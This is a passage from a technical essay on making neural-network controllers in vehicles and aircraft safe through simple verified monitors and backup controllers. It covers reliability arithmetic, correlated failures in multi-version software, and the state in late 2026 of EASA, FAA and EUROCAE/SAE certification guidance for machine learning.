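The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor used only distances measured by laser, not the camera. As the rover came closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, they simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave towards the walls, but the monitor slowed it and it finished the course.

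The researchers had tested the forward zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second. They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. They considered this safe because the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The side protection therefore relied on a limit inside the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

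### Multiplying two small probabilities

If a network fails independently of its monitor and backup, it can make a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and still meet the bound, provided that they leave at most one such error in 100,000 unhandled.

Testing can support each of these figures separately. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a dangerous error support the first, and ten aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate them in one year. For the second, engineers can insert dangerous commands in a simulator and check that the monitor and backup handle 300,000 of them in a row. Without a monitor, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours.

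Independence means the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network errs than at other times. Suppose one hour in a thousand is foggy, and fog affects both components as follows.

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the network, per hour | 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| Share of dangerous commands that the monitor misses | 0.000001 | 0.009 |

Averaged over all weather, the network errs once in 10,000 hours. Engineers who inserted dangerous commands at random times would find that the monitor missed one in 100,000, exactly as required. But nine-tenths of the network's real errors occur in fog, where the monitor is at its worst. Catastrophes therefore occur at a rate of

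0.001 × 0.09 × 0.009 ≈ 8 × 10^-7 per hour,

about 800 times the bound.

Observing the real system would take too long to reveal whether failures are linked. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, each pair of versions fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none. Engineers who assumed independence might then put the system's failure rate at 3 × 10^-10 per hour when it is about 10^-7.

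Testing a monitor raises the same difficulty. A network that errs once in 10,000 hours takes 3 billion hours to produce the 300,000 real errors the test needs. Inserting artificial errors is much quicker, but they have to occur in the same conditions as the real ones.

### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s, many engineers expected programs written by separate teams to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the outputs with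 those of a program that had already passed several million.

Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of the same tests. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures for that pair would be less than one.

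The students had made similar mistakes without conferring. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer keeps only a limited number of digits. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

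Using students was an obvious weakness, but the one with the most real-time programming experience wrote a program that shared several faults with the others. Advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that voting among three of these versions still improved reliability considerably on average. But nobody can calculate the improvement for a particular system by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

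Cost used to be another obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Language models have removed much of that cost, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Versions written by one model could easily share its mistakes. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same pictures will both tend to err on pictures unlike any in the training set.

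### A monitor with no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is justified. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

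Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that the main system fails when needed and the probability that the simple system, such as a monitor, is imperfect. A system is imperfect if it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. The two probabilities can be multiplied because conditions such as fog may make a faulty monitor more likely to miss an error but cannot put a fault into a monitor that has none. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which a faulty monitor fails every time the main system does.

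For a vehicle under continuous control, the result is

rate of catastrophe ≤ M + F × P.

F is the rate at which the network makes dangerous errors, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. M is the rate of failures in anything the network and monitor share, such as a sensor. A Simplex system also relies on its backup controller, so P must include the probability that the backup has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby regard values of P between 10^-2 and 10^-4 as credible for simple software that engineers have thoroughly analysed.

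| Network's dangerous errors per hour (F) | Failure-free hours to support F | Probability of an imperfect monitor (P) | F × P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 10^-2 | 10^-6 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 10^-4 | 10^-8 |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 10^-4 | 10^-9 |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 10^-2 | 10^-9 |

The third row meets the bound with evidence that a manufacturer could collect. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would accumulate 300,000 hours in one year, with the network running and a trusted system ready to take over.

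One remaining difficulty is that M also has to be below 10^-9. If the network and the monitor rely on the same radar, a fault in the radar can defeat both. For failures that affect both channels, the British nuclear regulator recommends never claiming a probability below 10^-5, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby think designers of monitored aircraft systems can make M much smaller than that, for example by limiting what the two parts share. In the rover, the network and the monitor shared both the laser and the software that turned its readings into distances.

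The other difficulty is interpreting the product, because every aircraft of the type has the same monitor. In the third row, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the monitor is faultless and prevents every catastrophe of the kind it covers. Otherwise, the fleet might suffer a catastrophe every 100,000 flight hours, which is 30 a year for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. The average over the two cases is one catastrophe in a billion hours, but a regulator might reasonably object to averaging them.

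An assessor's doubts about the two parts may also be linked. If the network fails because its developers misunderstood the requirements, they may have made the same mistake when they designed the monitor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in a follow-up paper, for a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule that doesn't assume the doubts are independent, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that one figure is below 10^-4 and 90 per cent sure that the other is too, the assessor can be 85 per cent sure that their product is below 10^-8.

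The network cannot be the possibly perfect part. Failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to claim perfection in a real application, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). A fully proved network of the ACAS Xu kind might be an exception, but it would need a monitor less.

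A simpler backup can also protect against timing errors. A network often runs on an ordinary operating system, where its running time can vary greatly. Burns and Littlewood propose pairing a full-featured computer, whose timing has only been measured, with a simpler one that runs only the critical code and whose worst-case timing has been proved. The system misses a deadline only if both computers do, so the same multiplication applies. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the backup also took over if the network's command was late.

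Reducing P requires proofs about ordinary code, which can take a lot of work. Engineers can avoid much of that work for a monitor by generating its code automatically. Littlewood and Rushby describe tools that turn a formal requirement into a provably correct monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as the system violates the requirement. Engineers would also have to prove that the switching rule matches the vehicle's motion, but the rule in the braking example is a single inequality. The work of proof is therefore not a strong objection to such monitors.

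### Checking the wrong thing

A monitor that meets its specification can still do harm if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset the data system, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

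In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks. Both had known faults, and the one the system rated healthier could not send commands. A separate component measured the fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but another computer discarded its warning unless both pump computers had failed. The designers probably added that condition to prevent false alarms.

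Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions taken directly from the safety case for the whole aircraft, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. For a network that steers a vehicle, the monitor would check, for example, that the vehicle stays on the runway or can stop before an obstacle. A monitor that only checked whether the network's outputs were in their normal range would miss an in-range command given at the wrong moment.

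### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) writes that a monitor can watch the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the state of the vehicle. The monitors in the braking and pendulum examples watch the vehicle. Others try to detect inputs unlike the training data, or patterns of activity inside the network that have previously accompanied poor results.

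Such a detector cannot be proved correct in the same way, because "unfamiliar" has no exact definition. Its designers choose a measure of distance from the training data and a threshold, then count how often the detector is right on test examples. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar pictures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar ones. At one picture a second, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If one picture in 100,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Even if all the network's dangerous errors came from unfamiliar pictures, the detector would reduce them only by a factor of 20, from one every 10,000 hours to one every 200,000.

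A better detector would still be hard to validate. Showing that it misses at most one unfamiliar picture in 100,000 would require testing it on 300,000 unfamiliar pictures without a miss. Those pictures would have to resemble the ones the vehicle will meet in service, but nobody can draw a random sample of unforeseen situations. A network can also make mistakes on familiar pictures, which the detector would let through.

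Littlewood and Rushby's argument does not apply to these detectors, because none of them could plausibly be perfect. Engineers would have to treat a detector as a second unreliable component whose failures may coincide with the network's. A detector can still make the network's errors rarer and so reduce F, provided engineers measure the two together. Nesti and colleagues left such detectors to future work.

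### Taxiing with three independent position estimates

Cofer's team at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace combined both kinds of monitor. They used a Boeing test platform called Deep Taxi, according to Assured Autonomy, the site of the American defence research programme that supported the work. A network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centre line, and the steering followed that estimate.

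Three monitors made the same estimate without the network. One used satellite navigation, another found the centre line with conventional image processing, and the third added up accelerations measured on board. A selector chose whichever estimate was most certain at the time. If the aircraft was too far from the centre line, or soon would be, another component ordered it to slow down or halt. The team generated both components automatically from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct.

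To provoke errors, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors slowed or halted the aircraft before it broke the safety limits. The demonstration did not measure how often the monitors would miss an error.

The order to slow down was meant to avoid unnecessary stops. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network and monitors have more time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. Cofer used it only to help decide when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after an intervention, and based the safety limits on the measured position.

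NASA researchers He and Schumann studied a similar system, a network that guides a drone along a runway. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, they combine statistical analysis before flight with monitoring during operation. They aim to produce the evidence needed to meet EASA's guidelines for machine learning.

### The standard ASTM F3269

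Cofer's design follows F3269, a drone standard published by ASTM. The 2017 edition describes how to "safely bound" the flight behaviour of a drone that contains a complex function, such as a neural network. The monitor and the backup must meet the usual requirements for critical software, but the complex function is exempt and can come from any source.

The standard's developers hoped the FAA would let manufacturers that use such an arrangement keep improving the complex function after certification without recertifying the whole aircraft. This would be a large advantage for a neural network, because each retraining otherwise invalidates the test record and the proofs.

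The advantage is smaller if the safety case has to meet a numerical bound. Retraining leaves P unchanged, but it may change F. If the new version errs ten times as often, the calculated rate of catastrophe rises tenfold. The makers would need fresh evidence about the new version's error rate. However, 300,000 hours would be enough, compared with 3 billion for a network without a monitor.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

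The best operating record for a system of this kind comes from fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. A pilot who loses consciousness or concentrates too hard on a target may fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such accidents cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detects an imminent impact, takes control at the last moment and pulls the aircraft up.

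According to Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, tests of the system ended in 2010 after 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (*Auto GCAS*).

By the rule of three, 1,670 pull-ups without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 560, which is about 180 times higher than the one in 100,000 in the earlier calculation. The 12 rescues add little evidence, because estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions when the system should have acted and did not. Even if there were none, 12 rescues would support an upper limit of only 22 per cent.

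The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. If a backup caught the same share of a network's dangerous errors, the network could make no more than one such error every 20 million hours to meet the bound. The system's record is strong evidence that a monitor can take over a fast aircraft and save lives, but its statistics alone do not support the bound. Meeting it would also require a proof, for example that a pull-up from any state in a defined region clears the terrain.

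The system also has an unusually good backup action, because the sky above a low-flying fighter is normally empty. Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because the escape manoeuvre may lead towards a third aircraft, or the intruder may turn the same way. Weber reports that the laboratory and its partners have also developed an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft and combined the two systems.

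### Functions without a safe backup

Littlewood and Rushby note that their first arrangement, in which either channel can act alone, suits systems with a safe state. A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, and a nuclear reactor can shut down. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it.

A conventional control law can serve as the backup for an undamaged airliner. But NASA tried neural networks in the F-15 to control aircraft after damage, when a conventional law might no longer work. The set of recoverable states could then be very small or empty, and the monitor would have nothing safe to switch to. In the X-62A trials, the pilots served as monitor and backup, but an aircraft meant to fly without a crew could not rely on them.

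A related problem arises when only the network can detect the danger. Checking a car's speed and position will not reveal that the network has missed a pedestrian. The rover's designers avoided this by using a laser to measure the distance to any obstacle, without trying to recognise what it was. That works in a corridor, but on a road, a vehicle that brakes hard for every object in front of it will brake for blowing rubbish, and a car behind may run into it.

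Unnecessary interventions can therefore be hazardous themselves. If a monitor wrongly halts aircraft on a busy runway once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in a million leads to a fatal collision, false alarms alone cause one fatal collision per billion hours, which is all the bound allows. The network cannot reduce this risk, because only the monitor can raise the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that where false alarms have serious consequences, the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes them may have to be as low as one in a million. They would accept about one in a thousand if tests also showed that a faulty monitor would raise false alarms only rarely.

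Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. If they can, one can object that a backup good enough to guarantee safety might as well do the whole job. This objection is strong for ACAS Xu's horizontal advisories, because a designer who has the exact diagrams of the standard's tables as a fallback gains little by running a network first.

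The objection is much weaker where the backup keeps the vehicle safe but does not complete the task. Halting on a taxiway prevents an accident but does not get the aircraft to the gate. Similarly, a controller that only brakes can protect a car whose network handles junctions, lane changes and parking. In such cases the vehicle depends on the network to be useful, while the backup limits the harm the network can do. The vehicle will, however, stop more often than it would with a perfect driver.

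## Development standards and the position of regulators

Monitors and backup controllers reduce how much a safety case depends on the network, but regulators still have to decide what evidence to accept for each part. For ordinary flight software, they rely on development assurance instead of a measured failure rate. Because that process suits neural networks badly, European and American regulators are working on a substitute, which they have so far limited to functions whose failure would not be catastrophic.

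### How regulators approve ordinary flight software

Engineers identify the worst failure condition that a function could cause and give the function a matching development assurance level. The software that performs the function normally takes the same level. The standard DO-178C lists the objectives that developers must meet for that level. RTCA and EUROCAE published it jointly, and the FAA and EASA accept it.

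| Level | Worst failure condition | Highest allowed rate per hour | DO-178C objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 26 | No requirement |
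| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | No requirement |

The rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, and developers who meet all 71 of its objectives cannot conclude from this alone that their program fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept that meeting the objectives makes a dangerous design error sufficiently unlikely.

Most of the objectives concern requirements and the links between them. Suppose a drone's collision avoidance program must turn the drone whenever an intruder is close and either ahead or fast. The developers break this into requirements precise enough to code from, write the code, and record which lines implement which requirement. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

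Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code ran, which engineers call *structural coverage*. In the example, a single test in which the drone turns would run the statement that orders the turn. Level B needs a second test in which it flies on. Level A needs four:

| Close? | Ahead? | Fast? | Turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
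| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show that "close" matters by itself. The first and third rows show the same for "ahead", and the last two for "fast". If a line of code hasn't run after the testers have covered every requirement, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program does something that nobody asked for. Measuring coverage can therefore reveal unintended behaviour.

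### Why the objectives fit a network badly

The program that runs an ACAS Xu network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Developers could easily write it to level A. Its main decision is whether a number is negative, and with 300 hidden neurons, both outcomes will occur on almost any input. One test is therefore enough for full coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Passing that test is almost no evidence that the network will behave correctly on other inputs, because its behaviour depends on 13,305 numbers that the coverage measure treats as data.

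A stricter measure could require a test for every combination of positive and negative neurons, but even an ACAS Xu network has far too many combinations to test. A looser measure could require each neuron to be positive in one test and negative in another. A modest number of random inputs might meet that requirement without showing whether the network does anything its designers did not intend.

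Tracing also falls short because requirements can be traced to the network as a whole but not to particular weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small computer on the aircraft, which can slightly change the network's behaviour. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, concluded in 2021 that the traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own.

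### Whether networks face a double standard

Defenders of neural networks can object that sceptics hold networks to a standard that no software meets. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10^-9 for conventional programs either, yet airliners use such programs. If the lack of a measured failure rate were enough to exclude a network, it would also exclude conventional programs.

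Regulators do not demand a measured rate, though this is a good answer to anyone who does. They want the developers of a network to provide as much confidence as DO-178C provides for other software at the same level. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, likewise wants AI to meet "the same standards as any other system", according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Since a network cannot usefully meet some of the existing objectives, regulators have to replace them, and some of the replacements are harder to meet. EASA, for example, wants a quantified limit on how often a network errs on new inputs, which developers of conventional software don't have to provide.

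Sceptics reply that reviewed code gives reasons for confidence that trained weights do not. One reason is the record of software developed this way. Commercial jets have flown more than a billion hours since the previous edition of DO-178C appeared in 1992. If no coding error in level A software caused a fatal accident during a billion of those hours, then by the rule of three the rate of such accidents would be below 3 × 10^-9 per hour for all the level A software on an aircraft together.

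The safety record of conventional software comes from many different programs, so it supports confidence in the development method more than in any one program. An assessor can still use it as prior evidence that the next program developed the same way will be safe. Neural networks have no comparable record in critical flight functions, and they cannot acquire one until regulators approve them for such functions. No one knows how much each development objective contributed to the record of conventional software, so it is hard to say which objectives a network could safely do without.

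The record also provides little evidence about wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its designers had specified, so tracing every line of code to its requirement would not have prevented the crashes.

The sceptics' reply fails for some networks. If a network receives only rounded inputs, engineers can compare its advisory with the ACAS Xu tables in every possible state. That is stronger evidence than a code review because it catches any mistake a reviewer could overlook. A proof that an independent program has checked is also stronger evidence than a code review.

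The reply is much more convincing for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, since nobody can write a complete specification to check it against. But a hand-written program for the same task would have the same problem. Its developers could trace each line to a requirement such as "find vertical edges", but reviewers would still not know whether meeting those requirements was enough to recognise every pedestrian. Much of the difficulty that people attribute to neural networks therefore comes from the tasks the networks perform.

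### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA replaces the missing objectives with *learning assurance*, an approach it worked out with Daedalean in joint projects. Learning assurance is meant to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and performs well on new inputs.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against the matching requirements. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, the steps would be:

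1. **Requirements.** Engineers state how accurate the estimates must be and define the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the network may operate, such as light, weather and speed.
2. **Data.** They collect and label images, check that these represent the whole domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test.
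3. **Planning the training.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success.
4. **Training.** They train several versions and select one.
5. **Verifying the trained network.** They test it on the images they have kept apart, check how it responds to noise and other small changes, and calculate a generalisation bound.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and show that the conversion has not made it worse. DO-178C applies to the code that runs it.
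7. **Verifying the converted network.** They repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer.
8. **Checking the whole.** They independently review the data and the training, and then test the complete system against the original requirements.

Steps 6 and 7 deal with the rounding problems that have invalidated some proofs about networks. EASA also requires developers to assess the effect of any later change to the hardware or software that runs the network. Developers need to qualify the training software (show that it is reliable) only if they claim that the training process guarantees a safe result. EASA prefers them to rely on checks of the finished network.

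Showing that the data cover the whole domain may be the hardest step. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each one contains, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Five variables with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, but 20 such variables give 10^20, far more than anyone could fill. Even a box that contains data may still contain inputs on which the network is wrong.

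*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify a network across a very large input space. A proof can cover a whole box of inputs at once, as in the first safety net for ACAS Xu. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable ways to meet its objectives. EASA's ForMuLA project with Collins was part of that work.

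For conventional software, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs if they can justify that the method is sound. Soundness would be easier to justify if a small program could check the proofs. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On the same principle, engineers could use an unqualified verifier, even one written by an AI system, provided they qualified the program that checks its proofs.

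EASA also wants engineers and investigators to be able to understand a network's behaviour as far as possible. Where they cannot, it expects additional safety measures to limit the remaining risk. A runtime monitor could be one such measure.

Following all eight steps would not by itself justify claiming a failure rate near 10^-9. The only numerical guarantee they always provide for new inputs is the generalisation bound, which cannot come near that figure. The rest of the process gives an assessor reasons to believe the network is good, but without a service record nobody knows how strong those reasons are.

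### Arguing from overarching properties

NASA and the FAA have been considering a different approach, in which developers argue directly that the finished product has three *overarching properties*:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the people who need the product actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

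The approach does not prescribe tests, coverage measures or other methods. Developers can use whatever evidence supports the argument, which is an advantage for a network that cannot usefully meet the objectives of DO-178C. For an ACAS Xu network with rounded inputs, a complete comparison with the tables would show correctness. It would also provide much of the evidence for innocuity, because it would leave no input on which the network could behave unexpectedly. Satisfying intent would depend on the tables themselves, and Jeannin and colleagues found that an early version of the airliner tables contained unsafe entries.

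*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more difficult case, a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing. The FAA sponsored the report but does not treat it as policy. Each of three cameras sends images to its own unit, which contains a filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The flight management system combines the three results and steers the aircraft.

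The researchers, most of them from GE Aerospace, found innocuity the hardest property to argue. It requires developers to identify parts of the product that no requirement calls for, and a network has no such identifiable parts. They therefore proposed listing every way the network could contribute to a dangerous failure and adding a requirement to deal with each one. They accepted that the network may sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has not seen. Since no requirement on the network can rule this out, another component may have to catch the mistake. They also acknowledged that the list of failures is hard to prove complete.

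Their example requires the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would detect three units failing in different ways. But if all three used the same network and it misread the same worn markings, they could agree on the wrong position and no alarm would sound. The filters do not prevent this, because they are meant to let ordinary images through. Stricter filters could block the images from all three cameras, and the aircraft would then lose its steering data, which the researchers also classify as catastrophic.

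One study used an existing network that other researchers had trained on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway. Its error score, which combines the errors in position and heading, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on morning images scored 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. The larger training set helped, but a safety case that relied on the average score would hide the weakness at night.

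The test set contained 26,396 images. Even if these had been independent samples of real landings and the network had made no serious error on any of them, the rule of three would limit its serious error rate only to about one image in 8,800. Paul and colleagues set out what the system's makers would have to show for level A, but did not claim to have shown that the system was safe enough. Much of that evidence would still have to come from proofs, tests or a reliable check on the network's output.

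### Europe's rules

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system acts under human oversight, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. Unlike the development assurance levels, these levels do not depend on how much harm a failure could do. Even a simple assistant could contribute to a catastrophe by giving pilots misleading information.

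Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, the current version of its guidance, dates from March 2024 and covers AI levels 1 and 2. It is not yet binding regulation, but EASA applies such guidance to individual projects through special conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that developers train offline from labelled examples, and none at assurance levels A or B. Functions whose failure would be catastrophic require level A, so under the guidance a network cannot perform one by itself.

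EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that aviation's high safety standards have led some applicants to turn to AI based on explicit rules and knowledge. An explicit method can work well when a complete specification exists, as shown by the exact diagrams that can replace the ACAS Xu networks.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for AI regulations. It sets out general requirements for AI levels 1 and 2, including how to assure a system and how people should supervise it. It covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and that safety-related systems may not continue learning in service. Developers may retrain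 a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

Public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet released a second proposal, planned for 2026, which is meant to apply the general requirements to specific areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

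In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds level 3 systems, which may operate with nobody present, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that researchers used for the spacecraft docking controller. Reinforcement learning does not fit easily into the W-shaped process because it has no fixed set of labelled examples to check. Consultation ended on 12 August, and in early December EASA still described the document as a proposal.

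Permission to automate more does not by itself extend to functions whose failure would be more dangerous, and EASA mentioned no change to the limit on assurance levels when it announced Issue 03. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035 or, before 2050, any level 3 system that people cannot override.

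### The joint standard and the FAA

EUROCAE and SAE are writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, that both regulators could accept, much as they accept DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which applies up to level C and only to networks that learn offline from labelled examples. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. An earlier draft drew about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot.

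The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The group plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The draft follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. According to the 2025 presentation, a deployed network counts as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, but safety also depends on its performance meeting set error thresholds. These ideas are compatible if the requirements specify how much error is acceptable. They do not help with a threshold of 10^-9, which the developers could not test. The presentation lists neither formal proofs nor runtime monitors among the draft's main safeguards.

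The FAA has worked from individual applications instead of writing general guidance first. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours starting with less critical functions and with networks that do not learn in service. In the first notable case, Collins Aerospace used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed to a method for showing that the network complied with the rules.

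According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants evidence of how accurate the network is, how confident the developers can be in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. It also wants to know whether the data cover every valid input and what the network does outside its intended conditions. Formal verification could help answer several of these questions, particularly the one about small input changes.

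This concern also matters to the dispute about double standards. If the FAA wants more direct evidence about neural networks than about conventional software, it is treating the two differently, but it has a reason to, because networks lack a service record.

| Document or policy | Position in early December 2026 | Assurance levels | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | In use for individual projects | C and below | Mainly offline learning from labelled examples; AI levels 1 and 2 |
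| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March | Initially limited | Learning from labelled and unlabelled data; AI levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August | No change announced | Adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and AI level 3 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December | C and below | Offline learning from labelled examples |
| FAA roadmap and individual approvals | Case by case | Starting at D | Networks that do not learn in service |

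The FAA and EASA are trying to coordinate their work. In June 2026 they said their leaders would regularly review certification methods and flight-deck automation, as Ryan reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). Without a common approach, manufacturers might have to produce two sets of evidence for the same network.

### A level C network inside a critical system

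A network limited to level C may still be allowed in some systems that could fail catastrophically. Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, engineers can sometimes divide a level A function between two independent parts. If a catastrophe requires both parts to go wrong, one may be at level A and the other at level C. A simple monitor with its backup controller could be at level A, and the network at level C.

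Under Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the rate that goes with level C, one failure in 100,000 hours, can meet the bound if the probability of a fault in the monitor or backup is no more than one in 10,000. The assurance levels do not supply either figure, so the developers would still have to justify both.

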